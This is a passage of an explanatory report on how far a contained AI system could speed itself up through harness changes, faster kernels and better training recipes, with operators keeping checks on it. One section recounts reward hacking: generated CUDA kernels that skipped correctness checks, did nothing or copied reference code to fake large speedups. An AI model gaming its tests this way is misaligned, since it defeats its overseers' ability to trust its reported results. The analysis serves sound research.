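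The final agents solved 2.5 and 2.2 times as many problems as the original. Their odds of solving a problem, which correspond to Turchin's comparison of wins to losses, rose 4-fold and 2.7-fold. To raise its odds tenfold from the same starting score on SWE-bench, an agent would have had to solve 71% of the problems.

Even these figures may be too high for a contained early human-level system, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very basic harness. Much of the gain came from adding tools that human engineers already knew how to build. A system whose makers had supplied good tools would have less to gain. But the models in this experiment were far less capable than a skilled programmer, and a better model might find changes they missed.

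SWE-bench Verified is also a weaker measure than it seemed in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve, about 28% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The faulty tests do not explain the agent's gain, since they affected the original and final versions alike. Prior exposure is a more serious problem, because a better harness might have helped the model use solutions from its training data. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence against this. The agent that developed on SWE-bench also raised its score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 28.9%, and they consider Polyglot less likely to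 have been part of the models' training.

### How much the gains fed on themselves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agent's improvements helped it find more improvements by running a version in which the original agent made every change, even as the agents it produced got better. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems, so about 60% of the gain on each benchmark did not depend on the improver getting better. The remaining 11 percentage points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the best estimate of what recursion added.

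That estimate is rough, because the difference between 38.0% and 28.0% on Polyglot is only five problems out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result was fairly stable, but Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs without self-improvement. Two other results support a real effect. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, while the full system kept improving. The full system also produced working offspring in 51.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% without self-improvement.

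This could still be a one-time gain rather than a process that keeps accelerating. The original agent could edit a file only by writing out the whole file again, which makes mistakes likely. Replacing this tool would make every later change more reliable, but the agent could not get the same gain twice. The experiment does not separate this gain from any others.

The archive made an even larger difference. Without it, the agent always modified its most recent working version, and it reached 23.0% on SWE-bench and finished at its starting score of 14.0% on Polyglot. When the system kept the archive but always chose the best version as the parent, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot. The successful line of descent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A search that required each version to outscore its parent would have discarded them.

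The archive also reduces the time needed for testing, which is the slowest part of the process in Turchin's account. A score of around 50% on 60 problems has a standard deviation of more than six points from chance alone, so most small changes are impossible to confirm. With the archive, the system doesn't need to confirm each change, because harmful changes produce low-scoring versions that rarely become parents, and the benefit of a useful change can show up over many descendants. If each problem takes an hour on the sealed cluster, testing 80 versions on 60 problems each would occupy the 125 copies for about 38 hours.

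In the experiment, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in fees for commercial models. The agent worked in a sandbox, a restricted environment where its command tool had no internet access but could install common software from a local copy. The main external dependencies were the models and the benchmark. One company's model wrote the changes, and a second company's model diagnosed what to change, because it reasoned better than the alternatives. People had written the benchmark problems and their tests. A contained system could use its own model for both jobs, but it would need a supply of problems with tests, either from its operators or written by itself. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, so the agent could not change its own selection process.

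### The limits of a frozen model

Replacing the model while keeping the harness shows how far the two depend on each other. Each row below compares the original harness with the one that developed on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Developed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
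| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, especially for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did no better than its predecessor with the original harness but considerably better with the new one, so it gained more from the new harness. The Polyglot results suggest the opposite. The new harness added only about one point to either Claude model's score, so it may mostly have corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original harness raised the Polyglot score to 32.0%, more than the 80 cycles of changes had achieved.

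A contained system cannot switch to a newer model without training one. The harness that reached 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59.5% with its successor, so the older model was limiting the score by the end of the search. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what their system can do, but leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The three similar results on Polyglot are equally consistent with a ceiling near 40% for o3-mini on those problems and with steady progress that stopped because every run ended after 80 cycles.

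Later systems have mostly changed the search method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade (the agent and its descendants). This addresses a weakness in the earlier design, which assumed that an agent that solves more coding problems is also better at improving itself. An agent with a modest score might produce better successors than one with a high score.

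The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its harness, particularly its tools, while it works on a problem, so it doesn't need a separate search lasting weeks. This approach would be attractive for a contained system because building a tool for the current problem uses few resources and the result immediately shows whether the tool helped.

Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, go further and let the program edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, as Lenat had hoped Eurisko would. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that they have improved performance in more than one field. An editable procedure gives gains another way to lead to later gains, because the system can improve how it searches as well as what it finds. But a frozen model still limits the system. A better search procedure can find the best harness for that model sooner, but there may still be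 many problems the model can't solve even with that harness.

### The size of cheap enhancements

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one system tested on two benchmarks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader estimate. It reviews published techniques for improving a model after its original training and groups them into five kinds: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (the part of the harness code that organises a model's work), selection among several solutions, and generation of training data.

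To compare techniques that help with different tasks, the researchers converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a model trained with five times as much computation scores 50%. A new prompt that raises the first model's score to 50% has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the existing weights, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

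These numbers measure how much a developer could save on training, not how many times better the model becomes, so they aren't directly comparable to Turchin's range, though they look close to it. In the example above, a gain of 5 raised the score by only a quarter. The numbers also apply to the models of 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason in steps and use tools, so prompts and harnesses that supplied those abilities would add less now.

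Containment would affect the five kinds differently. Davidson and colleagues give a web browser as an example of tool use, and that needs access to the outside world, but a calculator or a program that runs code can work without it. Prompting and scaffolding require only write access to the harness. Choosing among solutions requires a verifier, and generating training data helps only if the system can write to its weights and has enough computing time to retrain them. Most of these techniques would therefore remain available, but the system couldn't look up facts it doesn't already have.

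It is much less certain that the gains would multiply. If each of the five kinds were worth 5 times the training computation and all were independent, together they would be worth 3,125 times. But several do similar work. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scaffolding that divides a problem into steps both give the model more room to think, so the second may add little once the first is in place. Results with different models leave the same uncertainty, since one new harness was worth more with a better model and the other was worth almost nothing.

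Some enhancements also use more compute each time they run. Suppose a new harness like the SWE-bench agent's makes three full attempts at every problem and raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. In the time the original harness takes to attempt 300 problems and solve 60, the new one can attempt only 100 and solve 50. The new harness can solve harder problems, but on a fixed number of chips it solves fewer problems per day.

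## Faster code on the same hardware

Faster low-level code produces the same answers in less computing time, so a fixed number of chips can produce more of them. A harness that makes extra attempts instead uses more computing time to get better answers. The best-documented example of AI speeding up low-level code is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, including some that Google uses to train language models.

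### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people decide what counts as an improvement. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. For a kernel, the score can be the running time.

Each cycle begins with a parent program from a database of earlier candidates. AlphaEvolve puts the parent in a prompt, along with some other past programs and their scores, and asks a language model for a better version. The model replies with a passage to remove and its replacement. AlphaEvolve makes the edit and runs the result through the evaluation function, starting with small, easy tests to discard faulty programs early. Two of Google's Gemini models generated the edits, a faster one that supplied many ideas and a more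 capable one that supplied fewer but better ones.

Promising programs go into the database and can become parents. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, only high-ranking, correct programs enter, and the selection also preserves variety in traits such as length and complexity. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead kept every agent that still worked. When Novikov and colleagues removed the database, so that the model always started from the original program, the results were clearly worse on both mathematical problems they tried. On one of these problems, they also tested the smaller model alone, and it did worse than the two models together.

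AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models, where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. The computing time therefore depends mostly on how long each candidate takes to evaluate. If 5,000 candidate kernels each took a minute on one chip, the sealed cluster of 1,000 chips could test them all in five minutes. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 computing hours evaluating a single candidate. At 100 chip-hours each, testing all 5,000 would take the cluster about three weeks.

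### What it saved Google

Google's data centres assign each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor time and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve used a simulator built on records of past workloads to search for a better rule for ranking the available machines, and found a formula a few lines long. After Google adopted it everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Recovering the same percentage of the sealed cluster would free seven chips, one too few to run another copy of the model. The actual gain would be smaller, because a cluster that runs identical copies has little of the mismatch between free processor time and free memory that the formula corrects.

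The Gemini result came from speeding up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training a language model. The matrices are too large for a chip's fastest memory, so a kernel divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, then used half for the search and the rest for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one human experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

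The search took days, while engineers had needed several months for such work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the engineers' time as weeks rather than months. By either estimate, AlphaEvolve saved a much larger share of the engineers' time than of the chips' time.

It also sped up an attention kernel, which calculates how each word in a text relates to the others. The speedup was 32% for one widely used configuration ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement) and 15% for the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs. A compiler had already optimised this code heavily, and engineers rarely edit it by hand. The attention kernel belonged to a model in use, so a contained system could benefit from a similar change immediately, whereas a faster training kernel would help only if the system had permission to train.

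These searches relied on people to check results as well as to supply the evaluation function. Human experts confirmed that the final attention code was correct for every possible input, because the automatic tests had covered only random inputs. The tiling rule needed less checking, because tile size changes how a kernel divides the calculation but not what it calculates. A contained system with few reviewers would do well to prefer changes of that kind.

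### Amdahl's law and the Gemini kernel

Novikov and colleagues don't state what share of Gemini's training time the kernel took, but Amdahl's law gives an estimate. If a part that takes a share f of the total time becomes s times faster, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/s)

of the total. With s = 1.23, the expression in brackets is 0.187. A saving of 0.01 therefore implies that f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23% faster" instead means that the running time fell by 23%, f is 4.3%. The 1% is itself a rounded figure, and anything from 0.5% to 1.5% would fit it, so the true share could lie between roughly 2% and 8%.

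If the kernel originally took an estimated 5.3% of training time, making it infinitely fast would have made training only 1.056 times as fast. After the first improvement, the kernel takes 4.3% of the original training time, so another 23% speedup would save only 0.8%.

Larger gains have to come from many parts of the program. To make training ten times faster, AlphaEvolve would need about 229 successive improvements that each cut the current training time by 1%. Good targets may also run out, because the researchers chose this kernel deliberately. Alexander Novikov said in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that his team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact.

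The result is still a real case of a model speeding up the training of its successors. A 1% saving on a three-month training run brings the next model forward by about a day, so this improvement does very little to speed up the next improvement. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months. On the sealed cluster, where training a replacement would take five years, the saving would be 18 days.

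The AlphaEvolve paper suggests strengthening the feedback by training the next model on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the model can do unaided what now takes a long search. This could make the improver more capable as well as faster, but it requires permission to change the weights.

### Google's later reports

In December 2025, Google Cloud repeated the 1% figure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) gives no newer number for Gemini's training, but reports that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. In Google's database Spanner, AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%.

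The largest gains came from other companies. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its models of molecular forces about four times faster to train and use. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, add that Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. They also quote Kinaxis, a maker of supply-chain software, as saying that it cut the running time of its forecasting programs by more than 90% on test data, a speedup of more than the tenfold at the bottom of Turchin's range.

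All of these come from Google's promotion of a product, which features the most successful customers, and none includes enough detail for outsiders to check. Still, the contrast with Gemini's 1% is plausible, because Google's engineers had spent years on the code that trains Gemini, and a payments company has much less reason to tune its code as thoroughly. A contained system's gain would also depend on how much effort its makers had already spent. A system from a leading AI company would probably start with code tuned much more like Gemini's than Klarna's.

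### Running a fixed model faster

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose the model on the sealed cluster has 400 billion weights of 16 bits each and uses all of them for every token. Each of a copy's eight chips then holds 100 billion bytes of weights. If each chip can read 4 trillion bytes a second, which is about right for a modern AI chip, reading the weights takes a fortieth of a second. The copy can therefore write at most 40 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic code cannot raise that limit.

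The arithmetic for one token takes about 800 billion operations, two for each weight. If each chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, the eight chips finish in a ten-thousandth of a second and spend 99.6% of their time waiting for data. Three common methods reduce this waste without retraining the model.

Batching uses one reading of the weights to produce a token for each of many requests. In the example, the chips could handle 250 requests before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, so a copy could write up to 10,000 tokens a second in total. The gain is smaller in practice because each request has its own stored text, which also takes up memory and reading time. The cluster's 125 copies could therefore work on more than 125 tasks at once, but batching doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner, and requests may have to wait their turn. Anyone who runs a language model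 for many users already batches requests, so a contained system would have little left to gain from batching, though it might schedule the batches better.

Lower numerical precision means storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data the chips must read, which doubles the maximum speed of a single answer to 80 tokens a second. Going to 4 bits would double it again. Total output can rise as well, since many chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. But using fewer bits increases rounding error, which can make answers worse, and detecting a small loss of quality takes thousands of test tasks. If a system's makers already store its weights in 8 bits, going to 4 bits offers only the remaining twofold gain.

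The remaining method, speculative decoding, has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With a suitable rule for acceptance, the answers have exactly the same quality as if the large model had written every token. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, provided the ones before it passed. The average number of tokens per pass is then

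1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

If a small model can draft a token in 5% of the time the large model takes for one pass, drafting four tokens and checking them takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, and the system produces its answer 2.8 times as fast. The small model has to imitate the large one well, and the system must train it if its makers didn't supply one.

These gains don't simply multiply. Batching and speculative decoding both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. Once a batch of 250 requests uses all of that capacity, speculative decoding cuts total output by a third, because the large model has to check five positions to obtain 3.36 tokens. A contained system would have to choose between finishing one line of thought quickly and pursuing many at once. The best settings also vary with the workload. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a company, Pebble,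 that used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that predicts how fast a given setup will run. The new version cut the prediction error by 56%, which should help in choosing settings, though the company doesn't say how much faster its models became.

### The limits of the chips

No program can use more than 100% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. If a training run already uses 40%, perfect code would run the same calculation 2.5 times faster. A tenfold gain from utilization alone is possible only if the chips start below 10%, and a thousandfold gain only if they start below 0.1%. A single user's request in the example above uses about 0.4%, so the gain could be at most 250-fold, and ordinary batching would already have removed most of that waste.

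A program can get past this ceiling only by doing less work. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of a certain kind with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, used 49. The result was notable mathematically, but it reduced the number of multiplications by 2%.

A contained system also can't raise its memory speed, so it can only reduce the amount of data it moves. Chip makers can raise memory speed, and Google's TPU 8t has a special unit to ease language models' access to memory (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

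Across the industry, the cost of running models has fallen much faster than these limits suggest. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put software efficiency gains at about threefold a year for models whose weights are public. They also cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 13 by another measure. But prices also reflect competition and better chips, and the cheapest way to reach a given score is often to switch to a newer, smaller model, which a system with frozen weights can't do. Even at the threefold annual rate, which researchers throughout the industry contribute to, a tenfold gain would take about two years and a thousandfold gain more than six.

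### Speedups that were not real

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels in CUDA, the programming framework for Nvidia's chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

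Sakana tested its kernels on KernelBench, a benchmark described in *CudaForge* (2025) that has 250 tasks, from single operations to complete neural networks. A kernel passes if its output matches PyTorch's, and its score is the ratio of the two running times. The first paper, by Robert Lange and others at Sakana, called the resulting archive of kernels "verified". But a Twitter user who examined some of them found that the system had cheated. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that the system had exploited the test's memory handling to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had found other loopholes in the tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the test and promised a revised paper.

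A kernel can pass such a test without calculating anything. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, lists kernels that do nothing, so the test reads its result from reused memory, where the correct answer may still be stored. Other generated programs contain a new kernel but never call it and use an existing library instead.

The revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports that a new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the flawed tasks lowered the average to 1.49 times. Some of the fake speedups had been as high as 50 to 120 times, and a few results that large can badly distort an average. If 99 tasks average 1.5 times and one fake result is 100 times, the overall average is about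 2.5 times.

Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. On this benchmark, their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch on the forward pass, the calculation that produces a model's output. The gains were smaller on the backward pass, which training uses to work out how to adjust the weights. These speedups are relative to PyTorch's ordinary mode, so a system already running carefully tuned kernels would gain less.

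Systems other than Sakana's have cheated in this way too. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model trained to write kernels learned to copy the reference program, and that its developers stopped this by adding strict rules. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve code, including kernels, and compared the scores the agents could see with their results on hidden tasks. It describes agents that raised the visible score but did no better, or did worse, in more realistic tests.

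The chip's physical limits provide one defence against cheating. If a kernel must read 4 billion bytes and the chip reads 4 trillion a second, a correct kernel can't finish in less than a thousandth of a second. Engineers call the shortest possible time the "speed of light", and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses it to guide agents towards kernels with room for improvement. To compare its results fairly with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, the paper takes the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each task, checks it for cheating, and moves on to the next fastest if it fails the check.

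A contained system would need checks like these more than Sakana did, because an outsider found Sakana's mistake and no outsiders would be checking the sealed cluster. Its operators could keep the test where the system can't edit it, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko, and change the inputs often. They would soon notice a kernel that did nothing, because it would ruin the model's answers as soon as the system installed it. A kernel that is slightly wrong on rare inputs is more dangerous, because the model would keep using it while judging every later change.

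## Better training recipes found on small models

AlphaEvolve's faster kernels didn't change how Gemini learned. A model's training recipe consists of its architecture, its data, the rule for adjusting its weights, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. A better recipe reaches the same ability with fewer calculations, so the chips' top speed doesn't limit the gain. The sealed cluster would need five years to train a replacement at the original scale, but only six months with a recipe ten times as efficient. Searching for that recipe with full-size training runs would take too long, so the system would have to experiment on much smaller models, with no guarantee that the results would apply to a large one.

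### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million weights and must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting web text it has not seen. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

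The code for every record is public, so the competition can also be used to test AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. Its score was the share of the human speedup that it achieved. If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it scored 50%. Some agents also received hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a short paper explaining the improvement.

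Each agent had up to 20 hours on eight H100s, with a one-hour limit per program, and the average run took about 10 hours. The experiment covered 6,840 runs, using four models and five ways of organising the search. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best result with hints was 46%, from o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

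Another experiment tested whether an agent could build on its own progress. In the ordinary tasks, the agent started each time from human code. When o3-mini had to continue from its own code instead, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second (compared with about 60% when starting from human code) and none of the third. Recursive self-improvement requires an agent to build effectively on its own work, but o3-mini did worse starting from its own code than from human code.

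Those models date from early 2025, and agents have since set real records. METR lists four between late 2025 and early 2026, by systems from Hiverge AI, Intology, Aster Lab and Dualverse AI. It rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, although many recent human records were no deeper. Dualverse's agent also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. A human contributor shares the credit for each record, and the teams haven't disclosed how much computing time they used or how many attempts failed. The records therefore don't show what an unaided agent could achieve on a fixed budget.

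The human speedrun records show how much a contained system might miss without access to new papers and software. By METR's count, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented during the speedrun 1.6-fold. One contributor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. A contained system would already know most techniques published before its training ended, but its operators would have to supply any later ones.

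### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits a single file of about 630 lines, which contains a small language model and the program that trains it. After each edit, the program trains the model for five minutes on one chip and measures its error on unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the error falls. Because the training time is fixed, an edit can help either by fitting in more training steps or by making the model learn more in each step. A person writes only the agent's instructions, in plain English.

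In one early run, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. The changes that Garry's List reproduces mostly adjust settings such as learning rates, batch size and how much earlier text the model can use. Karpathy then tried the method on nanochat, his own program for training small models, which he had already spent considerable time improving. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. The agent experimented on a 12-layer model, but gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model.

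With these changes, the time needed to reach GPT-2's level on eight H100s fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had found, for example, that the attention calculation lacked a scaling factor and that one group of weights lacked regularization, which helps keep a model from fitting accidental patterns in its data (The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026)). A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog. The first round made training 1.12 times as fast and the second a further 1.09 times, for a combined speedup of 1.22 times.

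Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for better models that large companies have used for years. But many AutoML systems choose from options that people have listed. This agent could rewrite any line of the file, so it could fix an oversight that nobody had thought to list.

The twenty changes together add 12% to the speed, or about 0.6% each. A single short run can't reliably confirm so small a gain, so some of the changes may have appeared to help only by chance, but the test on the larger model confirmed that the set as a whole helped. The search took little compute, since 700 five-minute trials take about 58 hours on one chip. The sealed cluster could run all of them at once, but then the agent couldn't use the results of some trials to plan others.

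### Speedups and starting points

A much larger number comes from a test that Anthropic gives each of its new models. The model has to make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible, and the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the average speedup rose from about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

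According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, the program runs only on ordinary processors, without AI chips. Opus 4 averaged a 2.993-fold speedup, short of an expert solution's 4-fold, though some runs exceeded 4-fold. Because the new program has to pass the old one's checks, the task probably measures skill at writing fast code more than skill at finding new recipes.

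A 52-fold speedup also means that the original program spent 98% of its time on work that a better program could avoid. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speedup. The same calculation for the other cases shows how much the starting point matters:

| Starting program | Condition at the start | Speedup | Original time saved |
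|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test program | A person can make it 4 times faster in a day | 52 | 98% |
| NanoGPT speedrun, mostly by people | Basic, without many techniques already published | 31 | 97% |
| nanochat, two rounds of autoresearch | Karpathy had already tuned it | 1.22 | 18% |
| Gemini's training, by AlphaEvolve | Engineers had tuned it for years | 1.01 | 1% |

The Gemini figure is for only one kernel, so AI could save more there, but the last two programs are closer to what a leading company's system would start with.

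Anthropic's comparison between models is more informative than the multiple, because every model started with the same program. It shows that AI became far better at this kind of work within a year. But that improvement came from Anthropic training new models, which took more than a small program on an ordinary processor. The comparison with people is less complete, because Anthropic doesn't say how far a skilled person would get in a week or a month.

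### Gains that grow with scale

A real improvement to a small model may have a larger or smaller effect on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the main advances in language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and removed its modern features one at a time. They also compared it with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. For each change they measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cut training computation.

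Most features of the Transformer had a gain of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. This directly tests the assumption in Turchin's estimate that gains in separate parts multiply, and here that assumption overstated the total almost threefold.

Including published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and models that use only some of their weights for each token brings the total gain at small scale to a factor of about 76. But at the computing budgets of leading models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3,360 times. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes a factor of 352 at that scale, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total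 gain on a logarithmic scale.

Over eleven years, the totals average about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.1-fold at large scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the paper's estimates as 1.5 and 2.5. The tenfold gain that the sealed cluster needs would take nearly six years at 1.5-fold a year, or two and a half years at 2.5-fold. Both rates reflect the work of a whole research field, and an AI might be faster or slower.

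The large-scale figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and a small error in the measured trend would change it considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test data themselves, and they left out everything after 2023, including the training that teaches models to reason. But two earlier studies they cite also found a large gain from Transformers at moderate scale.

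Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from growing computing budgets. The budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the advantage of Transformers grew with them. A hardware cap would stop that growth. A system that is already a Transformer also already has this gain, so it would have to find something new to improve its training recipe.

### What a small trial can miss

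In these experiments, a model's avoidable error falls as a power of the training computation. Suppose it falls as C^(−0.09) under the old recipe and as C^(−0.10) under a new one, where C is the amount of computation. To match what the old recipe achieves with computation C, the new recipe needs C/g(C), and the gain g(C) grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.09/0.10) = C^0.1

A run 1,000 times larger therefore doubles the gain. If the new recipe is twice as efficient at full scale, a trial with a thousandth of the computation will show no gain. If it is 1.5 times as efficient at full scale, the trial will show a loss of 25%. A system that keeps only changes that help in trials will then reject the recipe, but it will accept an ordinary adjustment that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at every scale.

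A more careful system would compare recipes at several sizes and look for differences in how they scale. Gundlach and colleagues found the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs this way using small models, so some such gains can be found on a fixed budget. But they already knew which architecture had won. A system searching for the next successful architecture would have to test many candidates and tune each at every size to make the comparison fair. On the sealed cluster, trials of one candidate with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the original computation would take about 20 days in total, so the system could test only about 18 candidates in a year.

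People with far more resources have made this mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI experimented on fairly small models to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between a larger model and more data. Their rule gave too little to data. It performed about as well as the rule that replaced it in 2022 within the range they had tested, and did worse only at larger scales. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small sizes of the models and partly to how the team had counted weights and set up the start of training. A contained system might not discover a similar error until it had used years of computing time on a successor.

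Karpathy's experiments may contain a small example. In the early five-minute runs, the agent got better results by halving the batch size (the amount of text the model reads before each weight update) to about 262,000 tokens. On the nanochat leaderboard, where training takes hours, one improvement was raising the batch size to a million tokens. The programs also differed in other ways, but a short run benefits more from frequent updates. According to Mintlify, the leaderboard's rules guard against this by requiring a change to work at several model depths.

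Some discoveries still work after a much larger change of scale. The third record in the NanoGPT speedrun introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights. Muon was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which have thousands of times as many weights as the speedrun's model. An experiment on a small model can therefore find a recipe that helps a leading model. However, people invented Muon, and other developers had the computing power to confirm that it worked at large scale.

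### Cheaper training and cheaper trials

The training time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR cites a similar estimate by the economist Parker Whitfill, 707-fold on fixed hardware, and Gundlach's estimate that the cost fell about 75-fold. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the number of calculations fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the small-scale rate in Gundlach's paper, so the large drop in training time may not contradict the finding that progress at small scale is slow.

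Over seven years, that rate compounds to a 27- to 41-fold gain. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 in Whitfill's estimate must come from running the calculations faster, for example with lower precision and better attention kernels. Those gains are just as useful, but the chips limit how large they can get.

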